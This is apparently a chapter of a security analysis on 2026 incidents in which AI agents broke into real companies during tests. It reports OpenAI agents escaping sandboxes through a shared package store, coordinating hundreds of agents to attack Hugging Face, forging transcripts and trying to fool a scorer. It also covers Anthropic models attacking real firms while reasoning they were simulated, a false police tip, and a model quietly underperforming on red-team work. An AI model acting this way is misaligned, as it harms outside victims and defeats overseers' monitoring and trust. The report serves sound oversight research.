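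The gap appeared in the newer model, as the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially none. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

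Red-teaming could provoke similar doubts, because it asks a model to do things that would be harmful without permission. A tester that quietly stops early may produce the same empty report as one that searched hard and found nothing. In the invented example, a team that could break into nine in ten vulnerable systems raised the staff's confidence to 91% when it failed. If that team were an AI whose success rate fell in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's, from 16 to 10, it would get into about 56% of those systems. Its failure would then justify only about 70% confidence:

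0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44) ≈ 0.70

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured coding tasks, not break-ins. A model trained for authorised security work, such as GPT-6 Cyber, might have no such gap. But a laboratory could not assume that it would notice such a gap, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

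One possible check is to plant known flaws in a test system and count how many the AI reports. This should catch a model that is consistently careless or reluctant. It would be less reliable with a superintelligence, which might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. Using models from several developers could also help, because a rival's model may overlook different flaws and be reluctant in different cases. Hacktron did this in effect when it attacked OpenAI with Anthropic's model.

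The flaws an AI tester finds are useful even if its motives are unknown, because people can reproduce an attack and confirm the repair themselves. A laboratory can therefore use AI testers heavily to look for weaknesses while giving little weight to a report that lists none.

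## Incidents of 2026 and what they show about each surface

During tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies. The developers had asked most of these models to hack practice targets, but the models went beyond those targets. These cases are the best public evidence of how an AI behaves as an attacker. Two crimes by people, espionage that led to a conviction and a very large theft, show that older routes of attack still work.

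### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must exploit it to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work to measure everything the models could do.

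Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agree on most of what happened.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no direct internet access and no intended contact with the others. Many had tasks that were impossible, which nobody had planned. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

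(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal store of software packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

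The agents were mostly looking for information about how the test would be marked. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then worked on fooling the scorer, and some hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

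OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Of the 100 agents METR examined from the busiest joining period, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. METR ranked the scorer first for about 60% of them, but this ranking is uncertain because an AI did the sorting and the investigators did not check it closely. Whichever interest came first, the agents found no sign that Hugging Face's systems were involved in running their tasks. A company can therefore become a target because an AI wrongly guesses that the company holds something useful, and the company would not discover this risk by listing its own assets.

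The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents continued to move through OpenAI's research systems until 19 July. That day, some agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first agents would not have prevented this, because what they had learned was still in the shared store.

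### How the agents worked together

One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work. Some experiments required an agent to ruin its own chance of completing its task so that the rest could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

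The coordination was also sometimes clumsy. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which is the standard defence against spoofing.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, and another that held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access.

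The attack would fall between RAND's OC4 and OC5 grades by number of participants alone, but it lasted only days and relied partly on passwords that people had left exposed online.

### Which assumptions about isolation failed

OpenAI had several layers of protection, and the table lists the assumption that failed in each.

| Layer | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network | An agent with no direct internet access cannot reach the internet | The package store had a connection, and agents got out through it |
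| Separation of agents | Agents in different sandboxes cannot cooperate | All of them could use the same store, so they exchanged messages there |
| Repair | Fixing a known weakness restores isolation | OpenAI repaired the store on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were misusing it again on 8 July |
| Incident response | Staff who see an alert will recognise how serious it is | Staff traced suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and decided not to stop it |
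| Monitoring | Research tests need less monitoring than everyday internal use | Agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding |

The first two failures have the same cause. A data flow diagram of the test would have shown arrows from every sandbox to one shared store, and from the store to the outside world, each crossing a trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear where someone connects two systems, as happened here.

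The warning on 27 June came nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Agents had already used message boards during training in May. An internal team noticed some of this activity, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

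Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the connection three days later.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were so open about what they were doing, but it is less reassuring about an attacker that expects someone to read its reasoning.

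### How METR investigated

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. They estimate that this covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

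It needed that access because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Their analysis sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and in one case it failed to say plainly that an agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but is not confident that it would have caught them.

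The records were not entirely reliable. Agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while another ran, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained examples. All of these were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But forged records are a serious problem for any investigation that depends on them, and better forgeries would have been harder to find.

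METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is marked. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered whether a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

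The counts of agents and messages are probably the investigation's most reliable findings, because they come from a large body of records that the investigators could check in several ways. The explanation of why agents acted as they did is less reliable, because it depends on an AI's reading of what the agents wrote about themselves.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September after finding transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

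All four incidents happened in security exercises built by the red-teaming company Irregular. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No instruction said which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | What it made of signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth, but the model did so after it was unable to abort its task |
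| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database of real data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
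| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica at first, then realised that it was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September and now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It identifies two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

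The change of mind is based on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but did so less often when the correct reading would have meant giving up.

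The same method made the best-behaved model, an internal research model, look less safe. It had stopped its attack on its own, which Anthropic had welcomed in July as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Ditz and colleagues list knowledge of the situation as one of the conditions for oversight, and the monitor lost that knowledge in this case even though no one had set out to deceive it.

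Irregular and Anthropic both overlooked an open internet connection for months, which is a good reason to test the isolation of a testing environment before putting a capable model in it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic reported more cases from its tests and internal use. The cases included models exploiting flaws on outside servers and working around restrictions to get data available only for a fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

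The case in the headline involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending information to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

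Police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July, when OpenAI's agents were still loose in its research systems. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring works.

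The false tip is a clear example of the incidental harm that Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic's definition of sabotage to cover. It took only a permitted action in the wrong place and required no hacking or special ability.

### Other developers and other attackers

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so a misconfigured connection cannot fully account for its behaviour.

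Human attackers remain a threat. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied thousands of pages about the hardware and software behind Google's AI systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The copying took place in 2022 and 2023 and required legitimate access and patience. The case supports the RAND experts' view that insiders are a major risk even to companies with strong technical security.

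In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the attack depended more on what the tool was permitted to do than on how intelligent it was.

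### What the cases confirm and what they add

The table sorts the cases by the surface on which each attack began.

| Case | Where it began | What it reached | Known category | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Model | Infrastructure of OpenAI, Hugging Face and others | Elevation of privilege, information disclosure, tampering | Coordination between hundreds of agents |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Model and infrastructure | Outside companies' infrastructure | Wrongly configured systems, supply chain attacks | Mistaken or biased belief about being in a simulation |
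| False police tip | Model | A public service | Incidental harm | Harm through an action that the rules allowed |
| Google engineer | People | Company secrets | Insider theft | A proven case of a familiar route |
| Binance | People | An AI tool, then money | Deceiving staff, compromising an agent | A very large loss in which the victim's own AI played a part |

Each break-in involved something that RAND or STRIDE already lists, such as exposed credentials or excessive privileges. A laboratory that had checked its testing environments against those lists as carefully as its model weights would have had a good chance of preventing several of these incidents.

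Coordination between agents was only partly a surprise, since Gekker and colleagues had allowed for attacks directed by another AI system. But the sabotage pathways that Anthropic published in February describe what a single model might do, with little about what many models might do together. Defenders therefore need to consider what agents can reach collectively, because an agent with no useful permissions may still contribute to an attack if it can pass a message to one that has them.

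A mistaken belief about being in a simulation fits the existing categories less well. Analysts usually consider whether an attacker intends harm, but Mythos 5 attacked real companies while still pursuing the exercise it had been given. The belief also creates a problem for testers, because a developer that routinely tells models they are in a simulation gives them an excuse for harmful actions when they are not in one. Anthropic suggests that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the attacks.

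Some important categories have no example here. None of these AI models copied its own weights to an outside server, and nobody has reported a secret loyalty in any of them. There is also very little evidence about AI persuading the people in charge. The agents in the Hugging Face case did find a way to email a dataset's owner to ask for access. One of them raised the idea on the message board and asked for consent, and METR found that ethical objections stopped the plan. Oddly, these agents were willing to break into a company's servers but hesitated to send its users a misleading email, and nobody should count on the same hesitation in another model.

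### Rival readings

Commentators and the companies disagree about whether the main problem was alignment or ordinary security. The answer determines whether developers need to change how they train models or strengthen their security controls.

The best evidence for an alignment failure is that many agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," before the attack continued. OpenAI also found that in one training run that contributed to the internal model, the model probed systems outside its task more often as training went on, and some of this cheating earned rewards. These findings make it hard to blame the attack on one badly designed test.

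The models' behaviour may partly reflect the very artificial conditions. The agents had orders to hack something, no working filters and, in many cases, an impossible task. None of the investigations found a model pursuing a goal of its own beyond the test. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that customers get. But laboratories do much of their riskiest work internally, without those protections.

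Forrester, a research and advisory firm, put more weight on security. It pointed out that the models had a goal that rewarded exploitation and that neither the test nor the sandbox contained them. It wants companies to govern evaluations as strictly as the products they sell. The strongest support for this emphasis comes from Anthropic, which believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The ignored alert at OpenAI and the weak passwords that let Claude into some of its targets also support it.

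Better basic security would have slowed OpenAI's agents but might not have stopped them, because they also found previously unknown flaws and found a new way out the day after testing resumed. Security alone does not explain why models behave differently in the same environment. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, with the same open connection for every model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

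In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between the two. They accept that models can misbehave but argue that safety should not depend on perfecting the model. They favour familiar engineering measures such as limited privileges, monitoring and fail-safes. Applied to these incidents, their approach would treat the models' conduct as a real defect but rely mainly on the surrounding system to contain it.

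Their position fits the evidence better than either of the others, because changing the model and changing its surroundings both made a large difference. But part of the hundredfold improvement came from instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in the essay that an AI would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The incidents challenge this argument, because these models did their damage in the tests that were supposed to come first, and testing is low-stakes only if the test environment contains the model.

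### Limits of the evidence

The public knows only about the cases that someone detected and disclosed. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Anthropic's oldest case went undiscovered for about seven months. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers review the worst ones.

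The known attacks probably overrepresent open misbehaviour, because investigators found them largely by searching transcripts in which the models described what they were doing. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much less likely to appear in such a search. Most of the known cases also come from hacking tests with the filters off, so they are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

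Most of the accounts also come from the companies involved. Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts, weeks apart, show how much a first account can change. METR has agreed to independently investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This arrangement is broader than the one it had with OpenAI.

None of these systems was a superintelligence. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a checker that did not exist, and they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR's evidence covers. Many of their successes depended on human mistakes. A more capable attacker might need fewer mistakes, attract less attention and choose its targets better. It might also realise sooner that it was on the real internet, and these incidents give conflicting evidence about whether it would then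 stop.
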